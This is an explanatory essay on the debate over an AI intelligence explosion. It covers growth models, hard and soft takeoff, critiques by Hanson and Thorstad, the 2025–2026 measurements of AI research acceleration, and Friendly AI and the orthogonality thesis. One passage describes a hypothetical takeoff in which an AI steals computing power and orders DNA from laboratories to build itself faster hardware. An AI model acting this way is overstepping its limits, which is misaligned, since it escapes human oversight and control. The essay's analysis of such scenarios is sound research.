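When Yudkowsky put the idea to the Extropian list in November 1996, Hanson (1996) replied that computer power was not the same as smartness. During the 1998 exchange, Hanson quoted the essay's version as the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth. Yudkowsky (1998) replied in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* that he had meant it to illustrate positive feedback and that it was "not a technical argument". He saw no justification for assuming that the doublings would continue forever, or that AIs would have exactly the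 same abilities as human engineers. Hanson (1998) answered that it was still "by far the most technical argument" about timing that he could find on Yudkowsky's web pages.

Yudkowsky defended the scenario as a "least-case argument", because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any gain in intelligence beyond speed. This defence only partly succeeds, because the scenario also assumes endless doublings that each take the same amount of work. The omissions make the scenario too slow, but that assumption might make it far too fast, and nobody could say which error was larger.

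The machines must also do the research themselves for the loop to close. Yudkowsky later made this point in *Sustained Strong Recursion* by imagining that Intel's engineers received sealed computers from ten years in the future. He did not think Moore's law would suddenly run ten times as fast, because the engineers would still think with human brains.

The waits must shrink quickly enough for their sum to stay finite, but they need not halve each time. Ord credits Moravec with working out how quickly they must shrink. Suppose again that each generation of machines needs two years of work at the original speed. If the second generation is twice as fast as the first and the third three times as fast, the waits are 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 and so on. Their sum grows without limit, so the speed never becomes infinite. If the second generation is instead four times as fast and the third nine times, the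 waits are 2, 1/2, 2/9, 1/8 and so on, which add up to about 3.3 years. Moravec himself thought the assumptions behind an infinite result were too optimistic, according to *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020).

Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the *generation time*. If it has any lower limit, growth cannot reach infinity at a finite date. Suppose a factory needs at least a month to make each new kind of chip. In Yudkowsky's illustration, the time between doublings of computer speed would shorten for the first five doublings and then stay at one month. Computers would then become about 4,000 times faster every year, which is extremely fast but still exponential growth.

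### The growth equation

Yudkowsky's illustration covers only speed. A more general model makes the rate of improvement depend on the level already reached:

dI/dt = k·I^p

Here I is the AI's intelligence, dI/dt is the rate at which it rises, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent p describes the strength of the feedback. Doubling I multiplies dI/dt by 2^p, so the rate doubles if p = 1 and quadruples if p = 2.

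If p is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. It is exponential at p = 1, and above 1 the solution becomes infinite at a finite date. Suppose that I = 1 at the start, which could stand for human level, and that k = 0.5 a year. The solutions for three values of p, with t in years, are:

- for p = 0.5, I = (1 + t/4)²
- for p = 1, I = e^(t/2)
- for p = 2, I = 1/(1 − t/2)

The last formula divides by zero at t = 2, so the blow-up comes after two years.

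| p | I after 1 year | I after 2 years | Time to reach I = 10 | Time to reach I = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.25 | 8.6 years | 36 years |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.72 | 4.6 years | 9.2 years |
| 2 | 2.00 | infinite | 1.8 years | 1.98 years |

After one year the three curves are still close together, and someone with an imprecise measure of intelligence could confuse them. Values of p only slightly above 1 are even harder to recognise, because the curve looks much like an exponential for most of the time before it blows up. The blow-up comes at 1/(k(p − 1)) years, which is 20 years for p = 1.1.

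Yudkowsky's illustration corresponds to p = 2. Moore's law makes each gain proportional to the current speed, which supplies one factor of I, and the researchers' own acceleration supplies the other. In the equation, the blow-up comes after about 2.9 years instead of 4, because the AIs benefit from every small gain immediately, while in the illustration they wait for each doubling to finish.

Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The equation must stop working before the date when it predicts an infinite value, perhaps because the AI reaches a limit of physics, hardware or training data. The curve would then flatten into an S shape. A model can still be useful if it fits a large part of the rise.

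The equation also leaves out some possibilities. If dI/dt = k·I·log I, growth eventually outruns every exponential but remains finite at every date. According to Ord, Kurzweil preferred this version because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge. Accelerating growth therefore does not prove that a mathematical singularity is approaching. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If that pattern continued, it would grow faster than any exponential but never reach infinity.

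Deciding what I measures is also difficult. Elo chess ratings are logarithmic, so a steady rise in a program's rating means an exponential rise in its odds of beating a fixed opponent. The same progress has p = 0 on one scale and p = 1 on the other, so claims about exponential growth in intelligence mean little without a stated scale. Ord shows that whether a blow-up occurs does not depend on this choice, as long as each measure grows without limit whenever the other does.

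### The chain reaction

Yudkowsky compared the strong claim of his intelligence-explosion school to nuclear fission. If each improvement triggers on average r others of similar size, the first leads to r more, those lead to r² more, and so on. For r below 1 the total, including the first, is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r).

Suppose each improvement an AI makes to itself leads, on average, to r further improvements. Counting the first, the AI can expect two improvements in all if r is 0.5, ten if r is 0.9, and a hundred if r is 0.99. If r is 1 or more, the expected total has no limit. Small differences in r therefore change the total greatly when r is close to 1.

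r and p are different quantities, although the threshold for both is 1. An AI with r below 1 eventually stops improving, while the solution to the growth equation with p = 0.5 keeps rising forever. When r is above 1, growth does not necessarily become infinite at a finite date. For example, if every round of improvements takes the same time, the number of improvements only grows exponentially.

The pace depends on the length of a round as well as on r. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) illustrated this with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, in Enrico Fermi's pile of uranium and graphite in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It had risen about 16,000-fold when Fermi shut the pile down after 28 minutes. The doubling was that slow because 0.6% of the neutrons were released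 late, by the decay of fission products. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced a factor of 1.0006, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

So the same r can give a reaction 1,200 times faster. An AI that has to wait for new chip factories is like Fermi's pile, and an AI that can quickly rewrite its own software is closer to the dangerous version. Yudkowsky added that he was not arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent. The example illustrates what the numbers mean but gives no reason to think r is above 1 for AI.

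### Chalmers's version

Chalmers set out the argument with explicit premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
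2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers allowed centuries for "before long" and decades for "soon after". A *defeater* is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a ban on the research could be one. If AI design became too difficult for even the best machines, premise 3 would be false, but this would not count as a defeater, because the machines would lack the ability. If such limits counted as defeaters, the argument would show only that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it.

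In support of premise 1, Chalmers argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people should be able to produce it too. He also argued that people might one day simulate a brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour.

Premise 2 depends on whether people build the first AI by a method that can be improved to produce greater intelligence. Having children reliably creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at it does not produce geniuses. Simulating a brain has the same limit, because a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. Programs and learning algorithms can almost always be improved, so Chalmers expected that an AI made from them would soon lead to a better one.

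Premise 3 is Good's argument. It depends on what Chalmers called the *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine designs one that is 10% more intelligent than itself, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. If the gains instead halve with each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the machines never become more than about 21% more intelligent than the first. This is roughly the chain reaction with r = 0.5, where a first gain of 10% leads to a total gain of about 20%.

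Chalmers also showed that the argument needs only some ability that helps to produce more of itself, rather than a single thing called intelligence. Programming is an obvious candidate, because an AI that was good at it could write an AI that was better at it. The AI's other abilities would improve too only if they were related to programming ability, so an explosion in programming might not make an AI wiser. Chalmers found such a relation more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

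His conclusion is weaker than Good's. All his premises would still be true if superintelligence took decades to develop from human-level AI, so anyone who expects it to take days needs a further argument about speed.

### Hard and soft takeoff

A *hard takeoff* is a rise from human-level to superhuman AI that is too fast for people to correct their mistakes. In a *soft takeoff*, they have time to correct them. The boundary depends on how quickly people can notice a problem and agree on what to do, so no value of p or r marks it exactly.

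In the growth equation, a p of 1 or less gives a soft takeoff unless k is very large. With p = 1 and k = 0.5 per year, the AI takes more than nine years to go from human level to 100 times that. With k = 50 per year, it takes less than five weeks, so even exponential growth can be a hard takeoff if the machines work quickly enough.

If p stays clearly above 1, a hard takeoff eventually follows. With p = 2 and k = 0.5, the first tenfold rise takes 1.8 years, the next about nine weeks, and the one after that less than a week. People who kept up comfortably in the first year would have little warning of this acceleration.

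Yudkowsky described three cases for the chain reaction. If r is well below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle", in which AI improves a little and then stalls. If r is slightly above 1, the result is "intelligence combustion", a soft takeoff in which AIs gradually do more of the world's research and the economy grows faster and faster. He attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had predicted that the economy would take between a month and a year to double. Yudkowsky thought this pace would give people "some chance to react".

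A hard takeoff requires an r well above 1 and short rounds. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI first rewrites its software, or buys or steals more computing power. Once it has exhausted these quick improvements, it is clever enough to design proteins that work as tiny factories. It emails the DNA sequences to laboratories, some of which deliver within three days, and uses the results to build faster processors. At each stage the AI avoids the slow parts of the human economy. In his 1998 message, Yudkowsky guessed that the singularity would come between an hour and a year after someone built an AI of this kind.

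A takeoff could also change pace. Ord considers it plausible that AI would first improve exponentially at the speed of human research, then faster than exponentially as machines took over the work and shortened the generation time. Once the generation time could fall no further, growth would become exponential again, at machine speed, until the AI approached some ceiling. The hardness of the takeoff would depend heavily on how short the generation time became. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading AI companies to report their generation times.

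## Would self-improvement really run away?

The growth equation describes what follows if the feedback is strong enough, but it does not show that the feedback is that strong. Critics argued that it would be too weak, or that some slow step would limit it. Hanson raised the most serious objection in his comment for the 1998 exchange.

### The easy gains come first

Hanson considered a single engineer who tries to redesign itself to be 1% smarter. People who expect an explosion, he wrote, assume that this task stays equally hard as the engineer gets smarter. Suppose that the first 1% takes a week. The engineer then works 1% faster, so the next 1% takes slightly less than a week, and the whole infinite series of improvements takes less than two years:

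1 + 1/1.01 + 1/1.01² + … = 101 weeks.

Hanson expected the task to get harder, because anyone sensible makes the easiest improvements first. The outcome depends on how much harder it gets.

| Extra work for each further 1% | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 weeks | 25 weeks | 13 weeks |
| 1% more each time | 70 weeks | 70 weeks | 70 weeks |
| 2% more each time | 100 weeks | 200 weeks | 390 weeks |

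Only the engineer whose task never gets harder reaches infinite intelligence in a finite time. More generally, suppose that doubling an AI's intelligence multiplies the speed of its research by 2^s and the work needed for the next 1% gain in intelligence by 2^h. The exponent in the growth equation is then p = 1 + s − h. Growth is faster than exponential if s is larger than h, and slower if h is larger. In the table, s is 1 and h is 0, 1 or 2. Much of the later dispute is about how large s and h are.

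Hanson thought h was large. Schools teach the most valuable concepts first, so extra years of schooling eventually add less. Factory workers improve quickly when they start a job and slowly afterwards. Average IQ scores rose steadily through the twentieth century but did not accelerate. Computers had made engineers much more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, and Hanson concluded that design tasks had become harder as the engineers became smarter.

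Good's argument depends on machines using their intelligence to design more intelligent machines, and most of these examples have no such feedback. A student who learns calculus, for instance, does not use it to build a better brain. Moore's law is a fairer comparison because engineers used computers to design computers, but people still did most of the design work.

Yudkowsky looked for better evidence in his 2013 paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Its central question is the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra intelligence a mind gains by using its thinking to build better minds. One of his main examples was human evolution. Our brains are three to four times as large as a chimpanzee's, and they grew to that size within a few million years. Natural selection did not get better at finding improvements during that time, so if each improvement had been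 much harder to find than the last, brain growth should have nearly stopped. It did not, and Yudkowsky inferred that returns did not diminish sharply between apes and humans.

This is evidence against a large h over that range, but the range is narrow. Larger brains may also have become more valuable once our ancestors relied on language and tools, in which case selection for them grew stronger as further improvement became harder. The fossils contain no information about minds above the human level. Yudkowsky did not think he had settled the matter. He proposed that each side write down its assumed returns as explicit curves, so that others could check which curves history rules out.

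### Slow steps in a fast process

Max More accepted in 1998 that someone would build human-level AI, but he doubted that superintelligence would follow quickly and almost automatically. He also doubted that the world would then change within weeks.

More challenged the first assumption by pointing out that humans already have human-level intelligence, yet cognitive scientists have not used it to make anyone smarter. He thought a faster AI with no better ideas about intelligence would not do much better, because human researchers can already save time by dividing up the work. More underrated the advantages of software. An AI can copy itself, change the copy, test it and delete it if the change fails. Neuroscientists cannot do this with human brains. Dividing up work also does not speed up steps that have to be done in order. But More was right that extra speed alone might eventually stop being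 useful.

Max More doubted the second assumption for economic reasons. A superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and companies. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". His argument is strong against a sudden change in the whole economy but weaker against runaway self-improvement inside one laboratory, because an AI that needs only code and computers could improve a great deal before most businesses had adopted it.

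Whether self-improvement would run away depends on how much of AI research consists of slow steps. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, takes up an argument by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues that the slowest part of a process limits its overall speed. Suppose that AI can speed up nine-tenths of the work, while the remaining tenth takes as long as ever. If the AI does its share ten times as fast, the whole process runs 5.3 times as fast. If it does its share a hundred times as fast, the whole process still runs only 9.2 times as fast, and no AI can make it more than ten times as fast. In AI research, the remaining tenth might be waiting for training runs to finish or for a factory to make new chips.

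People who expect an explosion can accept the arithmetic, because research at ten times the present speed would still fit a decade of progress into a year. The share of research that stays slow can also shrink if researchers learn the same things from smaller experiments. A fixed wait in each round, like the month at the chip factory, rules out infinite growth in a finite time but not exponential growth. Bottlenecks are therefore a better argument against a takeoff within days than against one within years.

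### The debate of 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated these questions on Overcoming Bias in late 2008. Their posts fill most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), in which "foom" means very rapid self-improvement. They disagreed mainly about whether one project would pull far ahead of everyone else (a local takeoff) or many firms would speed up together because they trade and copy one another's ideas (an economy-wide takeoff).

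Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success, and why a small team of AIs should be any more likely to succeed.

Hanson's real example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. Hanson thought that if anyone was in a position to pull far ahead of the rest of the world, it was Engelbart. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson's explanation was that a few key insights are rarely enough. Most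 tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was not recursive enough. The team's tools improved, but the brains doing the inventing, like those of Intel's engineers, stayed the same.

Each man relied on a different kind of evidence. Hanson looked at how past innovations had spread and how far ahead the leaders had got. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every thousand years or so after the invention of farming, and every 15 years after the industrial revolution, so he could accept another enormous jump in the growth rate. But farming and industry had spread to many groups, because information leaked and people shared standards, and he expected AI to spread in the same way. He listed the conditions that let one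 competitor pull away, such as a design that depends on a few crucial choices, and asked which would apply to AI.

Yudkowsky thought that farming "sets too low a standard" and preferred two older comparisons, the origin of life and the arrival of human brains. Hanson agreed that the origin of life had been very unequal, since our form of life seems to have eliminated all others. Yudkowsky argued that human economic history had all happened with roughly the same brain, so it could not show what would happen when the brain itself began to change. Hanson distrusted theories about recursion that nobody had tested on a range of ordinary cases, but Yudkowsky thought no ordinary cases existed. More historical data could not resolve this dispute, because they disagreed about which history was relevant.

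Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what makes a mind powerful. Hanson believed it was a vast stock of knowledge, and he admired Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense facts into a computer by hand. Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights into the design of minds to matter more. The disagreement affects whether self-improvement would run away, because a small team could keep an insight to itself but could hardly assemble all of human knowledge in secret.

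Today's language models partly support both Hanson and Yudkowsky. They learn from an enormous body of text, as Hanson would have expected, but with fairly simple general methods and without people entering the facts. Large companies build them at great expense, with rivals close behind, which looks more like the world Hanson expected than like UberTool. However, Yudkowsky's prediction was about what happens once AI does the research without much human help, so the present race between companies does not test it.

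### Allen's complexity brake

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and later a large institute for brain research, made a different objection in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), an *MIT Technology Review* article written with the computer scientist Mark Greaves. They argued that faster hardware would not produce human-level AI without much better software, and that writing this software would require a deep scientific understanding of human thought. They did not expect progress toward that understanding to speed up predictably, because the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more special cases and new theories they need to describe it. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake".

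Kurzweil answered in the same magazine that the brain could not be as complicated as they thought. He estimated that the human genome, after compression, contains only about 50 million bytes, about half of which concern the brain. Since the brain has trillions of connections, he argued, most of its structure must come from repeating a limited number of patterns.

The estimate limits the length of the recipe, but a short recipe can produce something very hard to understand. For example, a few lines of code can generate patterns that nobody can predict without running the code. Kurzweil's reply therefore did not remove the brake.

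Engineers have since got around much of this objection by training large language models on data, without first developing a theory of human thought. These systems can program and prove theorems, even though nobody fully understands how they work inside. Allen and Greaves may have been right about how slowly people come to understand minds, but building capable AI required less understanding than they assumed. Their objection is now weaker than Hanson's, which applies to any search for improvements, whether or not the searchers understand what they find.

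### Thorstad's five reasons

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he gives five reasons to doubt the growth that is supposed to come next.

**The prediction of an intelligence explosion is extraordinary.** Even exponential growth can be too slow for an explosion. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, while Bostrom's model in *Superintelligence* reaches infinity after 18 months. The growth must also last until machines far surpass any human, and fast growth often stops early. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to world population that became infinite in 2026. Population growth slowed soon after 1960, and the population is now a little over eight billion. Thorstad concludes that predicting such sustained growth requires very strong evidence.

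Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson reply in *Rebooting the singularity* that critics have focused on the strong version of the hypothesis. They also defend a weak version, which they think has much better arguments behind it and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. This is a fair reply to Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence, but evidence for the weak version is not evidence that machines will quickly become thousands of times more intelligent than people.

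**Good ideas become harder to find.** Hanson made this objection, and figures from drug and chip research support it. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs, and in the 2000s it produced less than one. Moore's law is the most relevant case. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but only because the industry increased its research effort about 18-fold. Thorstad adds that using AI researchers would not help, because the difficulty lies in the problem itself.

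The chip figures weaken the case for runaway self-improvement less than they seem to, because ideas became harder to find far more slowly than chips improved. In those 43 years chips doubled about 21.5 times, which made them some three million times as dense. If research effort rose 18-fold over the same period, each doubling needed only about 14% more effort than the one before. In the terms used above, h was about 0.2. A self-improving system would pass the threshold if each doubling of its power increased its research effort by more than 14%. Whether self-improvement runs away then depends on s, the extra research that a more powerful machine can do.

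Thorstad argues that a single bottleneck is enough to keep self-improvement from running away. Besides the calculation about the tenth that is hard to speed up, he argues that some algorithms may already be close to the best possible, and that mines, power stations and chip plants take time to build. The replies given earlier apply here too.

**Physics imposes limits.** Packing more transistors on a chip makes it hotter, a new chip plant costs billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Yudkowsky's strong claim allows intelligence to stop rising at physical limits, so the disagreement is about how far away those limits are. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows human-level intelligence on a tiny fraction of the power a data centre uses. Programs may also have room to improve even if the present chips they run on are near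 their limits.

**Intelligence rises more slowly than computing power.** Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues that covers chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, researchers used exponentially more computing power over time, but performance improved only linearly. Thorstad also notes that the best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, and he doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

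This is Thorstad's most important argument, because it suggests that s is small. But the conclusion depends on the scale, since steady progress in Elo rating is exponential progress in the odds of winning. Neither scale measures how much useful research an AI can do, which is what matters for the argument.

Readers of *Rebooting the singularity* on the Effective Altruism Forum argued about this quantity. One objected that doubling the time a chatbot spends thinking does not double the quality of its answers, and that a second copy of an AI researcher brings no new ideas or background. A co-author of the paper replied by imagining that a laboratory could duplicate Ava, a talented researcher. The copies could work on different problems at the same time and retrain as needed, while a company that keeps hiring humans eventually has to settle for less talented ones. The objector answered that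 a company staffed only by copies of Ava would share all of her blind spots. Both arguments are plausible for different numbers of copies, since the tenth Ava would probably add nearly as much as the first, but the millionth probably would not.

Thorstad also examines the two best-known philosophical defences of the intelligence explosion. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by arguing that Alan Turing was only slightly more able than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Thorstad also argues that the comparison confuses intelligence with skill at designing machines, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been cleverer than he was without being able to do what he did. Both criticisms seem right.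 Chalmers's argument needs the returns to hold up over many rounds of improvement, which a single early success cannot show.

Bostrom calculated an AI's rate of improvement by dividing the effort that goes into improving it by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. To get an explosion in 18 months, he assumed that each further percentage gain stays equally hard, as it does for the engineer in the first row of the table. He based this on Moore's law, assuming that the research effort behind it had been roughly constant. Thorstad is right that it had not. Correcting this error alone would change little, because an h of 0.2 instead of 0 lowers p only from 2 to 1.8. Thorstad's other correction, that more transistors do not bring a proportional increase in intelligence, weakens Bostrom's argument more.

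### What AI researchers think

Thorstad says a "nontrivial minority" of AI researchers endorse the singularity hypothesis. Most surveys of researchers have focused on when human-level AI will arrive, but AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, also asked about an intelligence explosion. Its 2022 survey presented an argument for a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and development and, in less than five years, makes technological progress more than ten times as fast. Just over half of the researchers who answered gave this argument about an even chance or better of being broadly correct.

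Many of them chose "about even", so the result is not an endorsement, but it does show that the idea was no longer confined to a few futurists. Expertise in training neural networks also covers only part of the question, which depends just as much on how research productivity changes over time, a subject economists study. The researchers answered before AI could do much AI research, so they had little to go on besides the arguments already described.

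### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

By 2026 there was something to measure. It helps to know first which loop a measurement concerns. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of the research group Forethought distinguish explosions by how much of the process AI has taken over:

- In a software explosion, AI improves algorithms and training methods while the stock of chips stays the same.
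- In an AI-technology explosion, AI also designs better chips.
- In a full-stack explosion, AI and robots also build the chip factories and everything that the factories need.

The software loop could run fastest because it needs no new hardware, but it is also the most likely to run short of computing power for experiments. The full-stack loop avoids that shortage but would start much more slowly. Returns could therefore be below the threshold for software alone but above it for the whole industry. The recent measurements mostly concern software, but companies were buying more chips throughout the period, so none of them measured the software loop on its own.

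The best-known measurement is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI completes half the time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found in March 2025 that the time horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's plot had shown a doubling every four months, which is eightfold growth in a year, before the latest update in November 2026. For that update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

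A strengthening feedback loop would shorten the doubling time, but so would better training methods and more spending, even if AI contributed nothing to the research. The trend itself seems solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long humans need for each task, and the doubling times changed by less than 10%. However, a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

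The larger doubt is whether the tasks resemble research. A computer can check the answers to most of them, and companies can train models intensively on such tasks. METR also tried some that require judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The research group Epoch AI reports a similar limit in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*. It found faster progress on three measures, but these were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. If choosing a good research question remains difficult for AI, that step could become the stubborn tenth of the process.

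The companies can observe their own research directly, but their reports are hard to interpret. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, calls recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, by which he means that AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Faisal notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) that Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, and that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the self-improvement loop runs on its own.

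Even so, AI could be doing much of the work while progress only keeps its old pace, because the remaining improvements are harder. This would match Hanson's account of Moore's law. A company can also release models more often without making each one a larger advance. The release dates do not show what would have happened without AI's help, so they do not show how strong the feedback is.

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks there and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Their main measure was an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that Anthropic's scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about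 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause it.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different methods of analysis. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion. Employees' own impressions cannot replace that evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a reported fourfold productivity gain at the company, taken literally, would mean that AI helps as much as if every technical employee thought, wrote and held meetings four times as fast. It considers this very unlikely.

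Even a genuine doubling in the pace of research at Anthropic would not show whether self-improvement would run away. Hanson pointed out in 1998 that a one-time gain in thinking speed produces a one-time jump in output, and does not by itself make growth accelerate afterwards. One year of data is consistent both with research settling at twice its old pace and with the doubled pace soon producing a further doubling.

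Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three stages to see what the assessment adds. Better AI has to supply more research labour, more labour has to increase the total research effort, and more effort has to produce better AI. He thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate improvement in the models led to a large increase in labour. The second stage also looks stronger, since progress roughly doubled without hitting a shortage of computing power. This counts against economists who expected such a shortage to stop any gain at once, though one could still appear later. He raised his estimate of the third stage only a little.

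Davidson now expects AI to take over AI research sooner than he did before. He has changed his view only moderately on whether progress would then keep accelerating, and thinks it could still go either way. Without a lasting acceleration, he expects full automation to make AI progress two or three times as fast. No company has published a measurement that could distinguish these outcomes with the supply of computing power held fixed, and companies have little reason to stop buying chips to make one.

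## What made an AI "unfriendly", and why was that thought the default?

How fast an AI improves itself matters much less if its goals are good for people. Yudkowsky and Bostrom came to think that a powerful AI built without special care would not have such goals, and they tried to show this without assuming that it would be evil, like the machines in science fiction.

### Neither the evil robot nor the kind one

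Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, called the murderous machines of *The Matrix* and *Terminator 2* "obviously unFriendly", but he thought the films were wrong about how a machine would go bad. His shorter introduction, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), points out that film villains are hostile in human ways, even giving speeches to justify themselves to the hero. Human resentment depends on brain machinery that took millions of years to evolve. He wrote that such machinery would not appear in source code by itself, any more than pizzas would grow on palm trees.

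Sympathy and gratitude also evolved, so a programmer who assumes that any intelligent machine will have them is making the same kind of mistake as the screenwriter. Yudkowsky also rejected the common plot in which a robot's true nature emerges when the laws restraining it fail. An AI has no nature until someone designs one, so he thought the task was to build a mind that wants to help. Safeguards meant to stop it from acting on its wishes would come too late: "If the AI ever stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost."

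People picture machines as human even when they know better. Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft of his chapter for the 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited, described an experiment by the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil. Their subjects believed that God could attend to many things at once, but when they retold stories in which God saves people from drowning, they described God as being in one place and doing one thing at a time. Another group heard the same stories about a superintelligent computer called Uncomp and made the same mistake a little less often. Because the experiment tested only what people imagine, it gives equal reason to distrust comforting and frightening intuitions about AI.

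### The capital F

Yudkowsky defined Friendly AI by its behaviour rather than its inner workings. A Friendly AI is advanced enough to make plans in the real world, and its actions benefit people without harming them. An AI could be polite and still be unfriendly by this definition. He capitalised the word to separate this meaning from the everyday one. According to Alignment Forum's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia entry whose main text dates from 2014, a Friendly AI need not be personable, compassionate or even sentient.

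No short list of rules captures this behaviour. Yudkowsky thought an AI that kills someone would nearly always be unFriendly, but he wondered about a doctor who gives a dying patient a lethal injection at the patient's request. He also imagined a planet whose politicians fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both parties want fewer accidents, so a Friendly traffic controller would find out which side is safer and send the cars there. Programmers cannot list the right action for every such case in advance, so the AI has to understand the purpose of its instructions.

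The term "unfriendly" was less clear than "Friendly". *What is Friendly AI?* treats "hostile" and "unFriendly" as equivalents, while the abstract of *Creating Friendly AI* also lists "uncaring" among the ways an AI could turn out badly. Indifference soon became the main worry. An early version of the Alignment Forum entry counted as unfriendly every general AI that is not Friendly. Later editors made exceptions for AIs that are too weak to matter, that only answer questions, or that are dangerous now but on their way to becoming Friendly.

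Whether unfriendly AI is the default depends partly on what "unfriendly" means. If it just means "not Friendly", then it is the default as long as Friendliness is rare. If it means "enormously harmful", someone also has to explain why an AI with odd goals would cause enormous harm rather than do something harmless, such as prove theorems.

### Goals do not follow from intelligence

The argument that AI would be unfriendly by default begins with the claim that intelligence does not make a mind good. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called this the *orthogonality thesis*. He held that, with some caveats, an AI could combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. The name comes from the axes of a graph, which are orthogonal when a point's position on one does not restrict its position on the other.

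Bostrom (2003) wrote in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that designers would have to supply a superintelligence's motives. An obvious objection is that it would work out what is right, and Bostrom accepted that it might reason about ethics better than any human, in so far as ethical questions have correct answers. But a torturer can understand pain very well, and an AI might likewise know exactly what people value and not act on that knowledge. Anyone who rejects this reply has to believe that no mind can truly know what is right without being moved to do it. Some philosophers believe this, but few people on either side of the argument about AI relied on it. The economist Bryan Caplan disputed much of Yudkowsky's case but agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" (Caplan 2016).

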